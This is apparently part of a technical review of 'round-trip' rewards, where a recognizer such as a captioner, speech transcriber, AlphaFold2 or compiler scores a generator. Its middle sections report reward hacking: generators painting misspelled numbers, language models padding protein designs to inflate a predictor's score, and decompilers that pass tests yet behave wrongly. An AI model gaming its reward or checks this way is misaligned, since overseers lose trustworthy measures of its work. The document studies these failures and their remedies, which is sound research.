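BAGEL is a unified model that both interprets and generates images, so it can score the images it produces. Huang and colleagues compared this self-scoring with scoring by outside recognizers of various sizes. The numbers in the outside models' names give their size in billions of parameters.

| Recognizer scoring BAGEL's images | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
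|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL, with both image encoders | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| BAGEL, with its reading encoder only | 87.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

They conclude that a good match between recognizer and generator can matter as much as the recognizer's size. The table does show that a larger recognizer is not always better, since the 235-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one on all three tests. Size still helps up to a point. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 32-billion-parameter recognizer raised Z-Image's GenEval score to 82, compared with 77 for an 8-billion one.

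The evidence for matching is weaker. BAGEL's self-scoring beat the best outside recognizer by 1.2 points on GenEval but did slightly worse on both TIIF tests. Differences this small could be due to chance variation between training runs.

The self-scoring result also depends on an input that outside recognizers don't receive. BAGEL has one image encoder for reading and another for drawing, and the default reward uses both. With only the reading encoder, self-scoring did worse than scoring by Qwen3-VL-30B on all three tests. The drawing encoder may help because it represents images as the generator does, or because it provides more visual detail, which would help with any generator's images. Using BAGEL to score another generator would help separate these explanations.

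Results from a second unified model, OmniGen2, give somewhat better support. Its reading half has only 3 billion parameters, yet self-scoring raised OmniGen2's average over four benchmarks from 79.7 to 84.9, compared with 83.7 when Qwen3-VL-30B did the scoring. Each recognizer led to the higher score on two of the four benchmarks.

Self-scoring avoids the need to run a second large model during training. But the reading half isn't independent of the drawing half, so it may share and reward mistakes that an outside recognizer could correct, such as drawing storks for herons. Self-scoring can teach the drawing half to use information the reading half already has, but it can't add information that both halves lack. If training also changes weights that the reading half uses, the recognizer is no longer frozen. Neither GenEval nor TIIF-Bench uses BAGEL as the judge, so the gains on them show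 that shared errors did not dominate there. But such tests would reveal little about rare objects that both halves get wrong.

### Rewarding the captioner

The round trip can also start from an image, with the captioner as the generator. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, trained a language model of 3 billion parameters to caption images so that a frozen diffusion model could redraw them. The reward is the similarity between the original image $x$ and the redrawn image $\hat{x}$,

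$$r = \cos\big(f(x), f(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $f$ is CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors reflecting their content. Calculating the likelihood of the original image would be impractical, since a diffusion model gives no exact probability for a whole image.

According to the supplement to *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, the training used about 1,000 images, four samples for each, and a KL penalty with a weight of one millionth. The model learned to write longer, more detailed captions without being instructed to. The reward should have this effect, because each extra correct detail can make the redrawn image more similar to the original. When the researchers also trained the visual encoder, image quality collapsed and objects named in the captions were missing from the images, so they kept the encoder frozen.

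In the main version of this system, however, the diffusion model receives the captioner's internal state after the last word of the caption. Because the captioner has processed the image, this state can contain details that the caption leaves out, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the caption is complete. Separate judgements of the captions are better evidence. Four commercial language models preferred the trained captioner's descriptions to those of the original captioner 76.3% of the time on average. Against GPT-4o, the average was 47.2%, but individual judges' rates ranged from 21.2% to 89.4%.

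The training had mixed effects on other visual tasks. On MMT-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, the overall score barely changed, from 56.3 to 56.5. Scores rose by 7.0 points for locating objects, but fell by 6.2 for reading text and 11.6 for understanding documents. Perhaps the diffusion model draws text so poorly that an accurate transcription doesn't improve the redrawn image much.

Yan and colleagues emphasize much larger gains on some detailed tasks, such as a rise from 5% to 45% in detecting small objects and from 15% to 75% in recognizing the same person in different pictures. But random guessing scores 27% and 26% on these two tasks, so the original model did worse than chance, and some of the gain may come from answering in the expected format. The model's scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each test had only about 20 questions.

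### Recovering the action from a video

A *video world model* generates the next frames of a game or scene in response to a user's actions, such as walking forward or turning the camera. Rating the video is difficult because many different videos can be correct for the same actions. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, instead check whether the actions can be recovered. Their recognizer is an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the action from the frames around it. They used a frozen one trained on 2,000 hours of Minecraft play, which identifies key presses in real footage with about 90.6% accuracy. The reward is the share of actions that it recovers correctly:

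$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_i = a_i\right].$$

Actions are a good target for a round-trip reward because a correct video should reveal every one of them. The generator can therefore get nearly the full reward without hiding extra information in the video.

Ye and colleagues trained two kinds of world model with GRPO on 16-frame videos and found about 1,000 training samples were enough. They compared the reward with two alternatives, one based on pixel differences from the real video and one from a model trained on 180,000 human preferences. The table shows how well the inverse dynamics model could identify the actions (F1, higher is better) and how much the generated videos differed statistically from real ones (FVD, lower is better).

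| Reward | MineWorld F1 | MineWorld FVD | NFD F1 | NFD FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.70 | 231 | 0.77 | 184 |
| Pixel differences | 0.71 | 228 | 0.77 | 193 |
| Human preferences | 0.73 | 219 | 0.76 | 181 |
| Recovered actions | 0.81 | 207 | 0.83 | 180 |

Real videos have an F1 score of 0.87, so the trained models came close to the highest score the recognizer could be expected to give. With the pixel reward, the model unexpectedly learned to darken its videos, because part of the training footage was dark and darkening reduced the average error.

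The F1 gains overstate the improvement, because an inverse dynamics model supplies both the reward and the test score. The FVD scores don't depend on recovering actions, and they improved much less for NFD than for MineWorld. Human raters also preferred the trained models for both action-following and visual quality, but they judged only ten videos for each kind of model. It would be useful to score the videos with a held-out inverse dynamics model as well.

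### Playing the actions backwards

Even when a short video follows each action reasonably well, small errors can add up over hundreds of frames. These errors are hard to measure because nobody knows exactly what the last frame of an arbitrary sequence should look like. Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCycle*, solve this with reversible camera movements. If the camera moves forward, turns left, turns right by the same amount and then moves back, the last frame should match the first. The world model generates both halves of the trip, and the starting frame is used as the correct answer for the last one.

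The reward compares frames all along the route. For $m$ actions followed by their reverse, frame $i$ on the way out should match frame $2m-i$ on the way back:

$$R_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m} \exp\left[-\alpha\, d(o_i, o_{2m-i})\right].$$

Here $o_i$ is a frame, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the reward falls, and $d$ is the average distance that matching points have moved between two frames, measured by a point tracker. Comparing every pair gives more information about where the error began than comparing only the first and last frames. A second reward, introduced after 300 training steps, compares each frame from several repeats of the whole trip with the corresponding frame of the first trip.

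Returning to the start doesn't prove that the model followed the actions. A model could ignore them and repeat the first frame, just as a translator can pass a round-trip test by copying the source text. It could also move left for every "forward" and right for every "backward" and still end where it started. Gu and colleagues therefore add a reward for visual quality and another for following the actions. The action reward is based on an estimate of the camera's movement from the video, so it is itself an inverse reward. They also vary the length of the trips so that the model can't memorize when to turn back.

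WorldCycle trained WorldPlay, a world model with 8 billion parameters, for three days on eight H200 processors, starting from about 4,000 captioned images. The comparison was with WorldCompass, which starts from the same model but rewards only short clips. The tests matched points with a different program from the tracker that supplied the reward. On 125-frame videos, the average mismatch between outward and return frames was 0.057 for WorldPlay, 0.034 for WorldCompass and 0.019 for WorldCycle, a 44% reduction from WorldCompass. WorldCompass and WorldCycle followed simple actions with nearly the same accuracy (0.829 and 0.833).

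The largest gain was in combined actions, such as walking while turning, which are rare in ordinary training videos. WorldCycle followed these with an accuracy of 0.553, compared with 0.136 for WorldPlay, and scored about 11% higher than WorldCompass. In 381-frame videos, WorldCycle returned closer to its starting point than WorldPlay, reducing the mismatch between the first and last frames from 0.302 to 0.163. However, it still mostly failed to follow the actions at that length, with accuracy rising only from 0.073 to 0.095.

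### Recovering the words from speech

A speech recognizer can score a synthesizer in the same way as a captioner scores an image generator. The synthesizer reads a sentence aloud, the recognizer transcribes the audio, and a program compares the transcript with the original. The usual measure is the *word error rate*,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the original. If "the train leaves at nine" comes back as "the train leaves at five", the error rate is one fifth. The reward can be the negative of this rate, or the likelihood of the original words given the audio, as in PromptEcho. Likelihood gives a finer signal, because two recordings with perfect transcripts can still differ in how clearly they convey each word.

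As with actions in a video, a correct recording contains everything the recognizer has to recover, so clear speech can earn the full reward. But the recognizer may use context to fill in a mumbled word, which rewards poor pronunciation, or misspell an unfamiliar name that the synthesizer pronounced correctly. The transcript also omits the speaker's voice, timing and intonation, so a flat reading can score as well as a natural one.

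## How do generators exploit the recognizer that scores them?

Generators exploit a frozen recognizer by learning to produce outputs that it scores too highly. A frozen recognizer can't learn a hidden code with the generator, as CycleGAN's return generator did, but its errors stay the same throughout training, so the generator has thousands of updates in which to find them. A generator can also raise its score without fooling the recognizer, by sacrificing qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Both lead to *over-optimization*, in which the score keeps rising while independent ratings of the outputs level off or fall.

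### Painted numbers

In 2023 Black and colleagues also tried their LLaVA reward on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to paint text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". They knew of no general remedy.

The trick of writing text into the picture works because vision-language models learn from captioned pictures, and words that appear in a picture often appear in its caption too. A model that relies on those words does well on ordinary pictures. A generator that is bad at counting can also produce a misspelled word more easily than exactly six turtles.

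The same type of reward also made nearly all the images more like cartoons when the prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, although it did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that most pictures of animals doing human things in the original training data may be cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was adapting to its recognizer even when it drew the right content.

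*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a similar failure in robot control. A frozen vision-language model received images of each attempt and output whether the task was complete. In a nut-assembly task, it often reported success too early. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

### Exploitation and omission

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 for images from which a text-reading program could recover the words requested in the prompt, such as a name on a storefront. After 600 training steps, the text-reading score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Their average score from HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences and not used in this training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. The generator also got worse at drawing the right objects, and its GenEval score fell from 0.63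 to 0.52.

This failure is probably different from the one with the painted turtles. The program may well have read the signs correctly even as the pictures got worse in ways it doesn't measure. *Exploitation* means that the recognizer is wrong about the output, whereas *omission* means that it is right but the reward leaves out something people care about, such as beauty, tone of voice or safety. Prompts rarely say that the background should be sharp or that people should have two arms, so recovering the prompt doesn't test for either.

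A person can check whether the recognizer is wrong or the reward is incomplete by answering the recognizer's question about the same output. If the person counts eight turtles in an image and the recognizer counts six, the generator has fooled the recognizer. If both read the same words on a sign but the person dislikes the image, the reward omits something the person cares about. A better recognizer would correct the turtle count, but even a perfect text reader would not penalize a blurred background, because it checks only the words.

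Liu and colleagues' comparison of images from before and after PromptEcho training can't show whether training made the images uglier, because they told the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to ignore aesthetics, artistic quality and realism. They did ask it to check whether an image contained things that the prompt didn't mention, so it might have penalized painted text. They acknowledge that their reward may not work where the recognizer lacks expertise, and give photographic aesthetics as an example.

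### Clear but flat speech

*Prosody* is the pitch, rhythm and phrasing of speech. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, measured what happens to it when a transcriber supplies the reward. They began with a Korean speech synthesizer that they had already tuned on 18 hours of one speaker's customer-service calls. They then trained it with GRPO on 1.6 million lines of text, using the reward

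$$R = \left(\frac{0.6}{U_c} + \frac{0.4}{U_\ell}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $U_c$ and $U_\ell$ both fall from 1 towards 0, $U_c$ as the transcript's character error rate rises and $U_\ell$ as the likelihood score gets worse. A low value of either lowers the whole reward. Neither term measures pitch or phrasing.

For the test, 27 people listened to pairs of recordings and voted for the one with more natural pitch and flow. The researchers converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

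| Training | Character error rate | Elo rating from listeners |
|---|---|---|
| None after tuning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Transcription reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcription and speaker-similarity reward | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The transcription reward reduced transcription errors but made the speech much less pleasant. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 396 points means listeners would prefer the original synthesizer about 91% of the time. Pitch also varied less after training. This is a clear case of omission, since the drop in errors was real but the reward did not score how pleasant the speech sounded.

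Shin and colleagues then added a reward for sounding like the target speaker, but this did not measure the quality that was missing. Similarity scores rose, yet the synthesizer often failed to stop when the text ended, and its error rate reached 42.63%.

Their remedy replaced the automatic reward with human choices. In each round, they collected 200 new pairs of recordings in which a person had marked the more natural one, and trained the synthesizer on them with direct preference optimization. The second round got the highest rating of any system in the test, including three commercial ones. However, preference training started from the original synthesizer, before its speech had become flat, so it did not repair the flat speech. Its best version was rated only 40 points above the original, which predicts that listeners would prefer it about 56% of the time. With 596 votes spread across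 nine systems, that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gap between preference training and training on the transcription reward comes from the damage the transcription reward did.

Other researchers have tried to add the missing qualities to an automatic reward. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) notes that synthesizers trained on transcription tend to slow down, because slow speech is easier to transcribe. It penalizes recordings that are much longer or shorter than their group's median and rewards varied pitch. But the median isn't a fixed reference for natural speed, so the whole group could still gradually slow down. The pitch reward also can't distinguish expressive speech from random variation. *EmphTTS* (2026) rewards a narrower quality, emphasis.

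### Proteins that failed in the laboratory

Protein design provides a physical test of whether a search has fooled a recognizer. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts the shape from the sequence and estimates its own confidence. *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) used AlphaFold2 to design proteins made of several identical chains. The search started with a random sequence and made hundreds of small changes, favouring those that raised AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure, without specifying an exact shape. It edited a sequence instead of training a generator, but such a search can exploit a frozen model's errors in the same way.

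AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of 150 selected designs with good confidence, but almost none gave a useful amount of soluble protein in bacteria. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the expected size and signs of the expected fold.

The researchers then kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences with new ones from ProteinMPNN, a separate network trained on known protein structures to propose a sequence for a given shape. It is described in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022). Bacteria produced 71 of 96 redesigned proteins in large amounts, and the median yield was 247 milligrams per litre of culture, up from 9. Dauparas and colleagues count 73 soluble proteins in the same experiment. Fifty had about the right size, and at least 21 passed a stricter test for the right number of chains.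 Seven crystal structures matched the designs with a median error of 0.6 ångströms, less than half the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

Many of the shapes were therefore achievable, and the problem was the sequences. Wicky and colleagues suspect that the long search had fitted them to AlphaFold2's errors. Redesign left far fewer chances for this to happen, because ProteinMPNN wrote 24 to 48 sequences per shape without using AlphaFold2's score, and AlphaFold2 only helped to choose among them.

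Results from RoseTTAFold2, a held-out predictor, support this explanation. It confidently predicted structures for almost all the redesigned sequences but only a minority of the original ones. Some of the failures may still be due to what AlphaFold2 leaves out. It predicts a protein's shape, not whether bacteria can make it in soluble form, and ProteinMPNN's training on known proteins may have led it to choose sequences that meet this requirement.

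A smaller study, *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, had a similar result. Neither the original optimized sequence nor two first-round ProteinMPNN redesigns produced readily detectable protein, but six of eight sequences from later rounds did. *AlphaDesign*, which describes another system that searches with AlphaFold, also calls redesign by a separate model crucial.

Language models use cruder tricks when they design proteins to raise a predictor's score. *RosettaSearch* (2026) reports that the models repeated short patterns known to raise the predictor's confidence, added long runs of the amino acid alanine, and chose lengths that inflated the reward. When the prompt included a natural protein, the models sometimes returned it unchanged, much like a translator that copies its source text. The researchers added written feedback to discourage these designs but did not change the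 reward.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty makes a trick less attractive if it was rare before training. For a penalty of weight $\beta$, He and colleagues give the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs under the best possible generator:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $r$ is the reward. Suppose an image with painted text was originally a thousandth as likely as a correct image, but scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.02$, it ends up about a seventh as common as the correct image. With $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes 22 times as common. Correct images that the original generator rarely made face the same penalty, so a stronger penalty also slows useful learning.

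He and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to images whose reward looked suspicious. They ranked each image within its batch by text-reading score and compared that rank with its average rank under two other reward models. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text reading but only 20% on the others would count as highly suspicious. They penalized about 10% of images. The method, GARDO, also updates the reference model during training and gives larger rewards to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

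The table compares several versions after 600 steps. HPSv3 played no part in the training or in choosing which images to penalize.

| Training | Text-reading score | HPSv3 rating | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
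| Selective penalty, no variety bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| Selective penalty and variety bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

Removing the division by the standard deviation helped a little. When all the images in a group have nearly the same score, this division turns tiny and often meaningless differences into large advantages.

The ordinary KL penalty protected quality, but the text-reading score also rose less, so the penalty may only have delayed the loss of quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) supports that explanation. When its runs with and without a KL penalty reached similar rewards, the images showed similar faults, which suggests the penalty had mainly delayed the faults.

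GARDO gives better evidence that a penalty can do more than delay exploitation. At a text-reading score of 0.92, its images had an HPSv3 rating of 9.75, compared with 8.32 without a penalty. The variety bonus accounts for part of that gap, since the selective penalty alone gave 9.22. When training continued to 1,400 steps, the text-reading score rose to 0.96 but the rating fell to 9.51. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced blank white backgrounds while keeping rewards high.

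Another option is to keep the generator close to real images instead of to an earlier version of itself. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one such method, DDRL, which its developers tested in more than a million processor-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations.

Early stopping requires regular checks by people or by a model outside the training loop, because the reward is still rising when training should stop. There may also be little time to act, since Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone could produce simplified scenes with missing backgrounds very early. Adding a human-preference reward delayed the problem and made it milder. The team still recommends early stopping because the shortcuts could return with enough training.

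### Why several recognizers can share a weakness

Averaging several recognizers removes errors only if they make different ones. Suppose $K$ recognizers have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging four recognizers leaves 62.5% of the original variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Training makes this worse because it moves the generator toward outputs on which the shared error is largest.

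Recognizers often share errors because they have common origins. Many image reward models are built on the same pretrained network, such as CLIP. Even separately built models learn mostly from real photographs and ordinary captions, which contain few people with three arms, so a model can do well on this data without learning to detect an extra arm. Useful cues can also cause shared errors, since any model that has learned to rely on words in pictures could accept the painted "sixx".

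In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested eight reward models for a shared weakness. They collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one normal image and one with a visible defect, such as a distorted object. A reward model got full credit for scoring the normal image higher and half credit for a tie, so guessing would give 0.50. The eight models scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and two were worse than guessing, so a vote among them would not reliably catch the defects. An object detector gave tied scores to 143 pairs.

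The same researchers trained the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. HPS, which predicts human preferences, led to bright, oversaturated images. The object detector led to simple scenes centred on the objects in the prompt. Duplicated limbs and distorted objects appeared with every reward, including the two combined.

They therefore built a reward for the missing quality, ArtifactReward. They used about 200 labelled images to refine a question about visual defects for a vision-language model. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no", and it scored 0.80 on the image pairs. The table shows how GPT-4o, which supplied none of the rewards, rated images from the 7-billion-parameter generator.

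| Reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Object detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Each reward on its own made the images less realistic. Combining HPS and the object detector brought realism slightly above its starting level, so using several recognizers helped. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism by more than the combination had, but reduced beauty somewhat. ArtifactReward is also a frozen recognizer, so with longer training the generator could exploit its errors as well.

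### Held-out recognizers

*Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information* (Li, Vlachos and Bryant, 2025) tested in the laboratory whether a held-out recognizer can detect exploitation. The researchers searched for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that would bind to a target protein, using a modified AlphaFold2 to score up to 1,000 rounds of mutations. They then checked the results with AlphaFold-Multimer, a related network trained on protein complexes. For each of 13 peptide lengths, they made one peptide that both networks rated well and one that only AlphaFold2 rated well.

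Five of the 13 peptides that both networks supported bound to the target at the required strength, compared with two of the 13 that AlphaFold-Multimer rejected. (One figure legend gives six instead of five.) The difference favors the AlphaFold-Multimer check, but if the check made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. Eight of the 13 peptides that both networks supported did not bind strongly enough, although Li and colleagues argue that two independently trained networks are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer.

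RoseTTAFold2's predictions gave a clearer warning about the symmetric proteins, even though it was also trained on known structures. A held-out model can detect errors specific to the model that guided the search, but it is much less likely to detect a gap in what both have learned. It also can't reveal that a design lacks some quality unless it measures that quality. In *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery*, AlphaFold2's confidence was high for every redesigned protein, so it didn't distinguish those that later worked well from those that didn't.

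Some design systems now include several safeguards. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft optimizes a protein against AlphaFold-Multimer, then uses a version of ProteinMPNN to rewrite the parts that don't touch the target. It checks the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that was never trained on protein complexes. The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, outside users obtained peptides that bound to two of the proteins they tried, but detected no binding in a third case. None of these results isolates the effect of the final check.

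A recognizer is no longer a held-out test once researchers use it to choose which outputs to keep. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* discusses the hypothesis that some methods look better than others partly because the predictor that guides their search also decides which designs pass. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports scores from the predictor that guided its search separately from those of AlphaFold2 and Rosetta, a physics-based program, so readers can see whether the gains carry over to the other two.

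## What changes when the output is code, a formal statement or a molecule?

When the output is code, a formal statement or a molecule, a program can use rules to carry out or check part of the return trip. In that part, the generator can't exploit a recognizer's mistakes the way it did when it painted "sixx" above its turtles. It can still exploit whatever the rules don't cover, such as untested inputs or the readability of the code. The table starts with the tasks in which most of the loop is exact.

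| Task | Return trip | Comparison | What a perfect score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code to source code | Compiler | Bytes, or outputs on test inputs | Unreadable code, untested inputs |
| Picture to drawing code | Renderer | Difference between two images | Code that nobody could edit |
| Code to English description | Language model | Tests | Bugs that the description repeats |
| Mathematics to a proof language | Language model | Usually another language model | Symbols that change meaning between the two |
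| Molecule to description or ingredients | Language model | Likelihood of the original | Mistakes that both directions share |

### Recompiling a decompiler's output

A compiler turns source code into machine code and usually discards variable names, comments and most type information. A *decompiler* tries to recover source code from machine code, which helps security analysts study programs whose source they don't have. Here the generator takes machine code as input and outputs source code, and an ordinary compiler is the exact inverse. The comparison between the recompiled code and the original can require identical bytes or only identical behavior on tests.

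In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) compared bytes to select outputs, not to train the model. Their language model wrote 32 versions of the source code for each function. They compiled each version and measured how far its bytes were from the original's. On one set of optimized C functions, choosing the closest version instead of a single sample raised the share that passed the tests from 59.1% to 81.1%, and the share with matching bytes from 38.0% to 70.9%. A separate network that judges whether two pieces of machine code are equivalent raised the share that passed the tests to 83.9%. At least one of the 32 versions was correct for 88.3% of functions, so better selection could add little more.

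A byte-for-byte match is close to proof that the source code is correct, because the same instructions do the same thing. The comparison ignores addresses that a later step fills in, however, so it could miss a call to the wrong function. A near match is much weaker evidence. In one example, a correct version and an incorrect one were equally far from the original bytes. The method also needs the original compiler and settings, since a different compiler can turn correct source code into different bytes.

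Training rewards more often use tests. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave each output −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed or ran too long, −0.3 if it produced a wrong answer, and 1 if it passed every test. They added smaller rewards for valid C and for similarity to the original source code. The model had up to three attempts at each function and received the compiler errors or failed tests after each one. The table gives the percentage of functions that passed every test, for models that start from a traditional decompiler's output. HumanEval and MBPP are both sets of short programming problems, written here in C.

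| Model size | HumanEval, supervised training | HumanEval, with reinforcement learning | MBPP, supervised training | MBPP, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 63.9 | 91.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 72.8 | 94.1 | 62.2 | 64.8 |
| 30 billion | 77.1 | 98.7 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

Every model improved, but the gains were much smaller on MBPP. The researchers used HumanEval to choose the reward weights, so MBPP is probably the fairer test. The models also depended on the tools used in training. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score fell from 94.1% to 65.3% with a different compiler and to 50.6% with a different traditional decompiler.

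The exact check and a comparison with the original source code both improved the results. When Liu, Sun and colleagues removed the compilation and test reward from the training of a small model that reads machine instructions directly, its HumanEval score fell from 73.2% to 61.8%. Removing the reward for matching how data flows through the original source lowered it to 60.8%. The data-flow reward requires the original source, so it is available only for training examples.

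*RlDecompiler* also combines compilation, tests and similarity of syntax. *SK2Decompile* (2025) uses a weaker check that doesn't run the code. It rewards code that compiles and contains the right placeholder names, and trains a second stage to produce code that resembles the original source.

### What the tests miss

Passing a fixed set of tests does not prove that two programs behave alike. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) ran original and decompiled functions on the same new inputs. They produced these inputs by *fuzzing*, which automatically generates inputs that reach as much of a program as possible. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every test in their benchmark, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input. The true rate may be higher, because fuzzing doesn't cover every input either.

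One function in the study converts an index into a position on a grid whose columns are six units wide, except for a narrower last column. None of the benchmark's ten tests reached the last column. SK2Decompile's version passed all ten but matched the original on only 70 of 100 new inputs, because it used one variable for both the fixed width of six and the width that changes at the last column.

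A reward for compiling can favour a decompiler whose code is correct less often. On 291 functions from GitHub projects, the traditional decompiler Ghidra produced code that compiled for 75% and behaved correctly for 74%. LLM4Decompile, a language model that rewrites Ghidra's output, produced code that compiled for 90% but behaved correctly for only 62%. Ghidra marks what it can't determine with placeholders, which often stop the code from compiling. Language models tend to replace these placeholders with plausible inventions. Among the language models' compiled outputs for GitHub functions, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the rest. Language models may invent more when functions are harder, which would explain some of this difference.

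Errors in decompiled code can hide security flaws. In 25 of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, LLM4Decompile's code compiled but no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw, so an analyst who tested it would conclude that the flaw wasn't there.

Liu, Raff and Micinski also got far worse results from AutoDecompiler than its developers did. Only 8% to 25% of its outputs compiled on HumanEval and MBPP, while the developers report 82% to 98% on the same benchmarks for the version that reads machine instructions. Harder functions can't explain the difference, so the test conditions must have differed, perhaps in whether the model received error messages and further attempts.

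### Correct code that is hard to read

Even a perfect check of behavior can't determine which source code is best, because many source programs compile to the same machine code. *D-LiFT* (Zou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows two short programs that compile to the same binary even though they differ on nearly every line, including their variable names and the kind of loop they use. A reward based on recompilation gives both the same score.

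Traditional decompilers can produce code that is correct but hard to read. After Shypula and colleagues improved how the Ghidra decompiler exports its results, 80.3% of its decompiled functions passed the tests, almost as many as with their own full system. But the code was full of names like "iVar1" and jumps between labelled lines. Its average edit distance from the original source was 70.7% of the text's length, compared with 59.2% for a single sample from their language model.

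Optimizing for recompilation can make readable code worse. In *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, Archibald and Thijssen (2026) asked a language-model agent to revise decompiled code repeatedly. They gave it a score for how closely the structure of the recompiled program matched the original, but didn't train the model. The scores rose from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.85 and 0.95 within a few rounds, but the code became harder to read because the easiest way to score well was to stay close to the machine code. In a function that adds up a list, for example, the clear name "result" became "rax", the name of a processor register.

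They then made readability the goal and similarity a condition. The new score is

$$\text{QRS} = B \times C, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if structural similarity} \ge 0.85,\\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ combines how predictable the code is to a small language model, how simple its structure is, and how few style violations it contains. Across 210 simple programs, the average score rose by 0.42, or by 0.51 when the agent could run a compiler. Much of the increase probably came from $B$, since the initial code didn't compile and fixing that alone multiplies the score by ten. No people rated the results, so the gain in real readability is uncertain.

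Zou and colleagues used the same principle in training. Their reward first checks that the code compiles, then uses *symbolic execution*, which analyzes a program using symbols instead of particular inputs, to compare the code's behavior with the original binary's. Only code that passes both checks can earn credit for readability. The checks address a common problem, since language models had introduced errors into an average of 44.2% of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled correctly. In one case, a model replaced the error code 0x16, which is 22 in decimal, with the name for error 16, so the new code read well but handled the wrong error.

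By the paper's own score, the complete system improved 68.2% of the functions that Ghidra had decompiled accurately, but only about 8% of those it had decompiled inaccurately. The system keeps Ghidra's version if neither the trained nor the original language model produces a better one, which limits the damage from a bad rewrite.

### Rendering a drawing

A similar loop can train a model to turn a picture into drawing code, such as the SVG format that many logos use. The model writes instructions for shapes and colours, and a renderer turns them back into an image. The renderer is exact, but small differences from the original picture are normal, so the reward must measure how much they matter.

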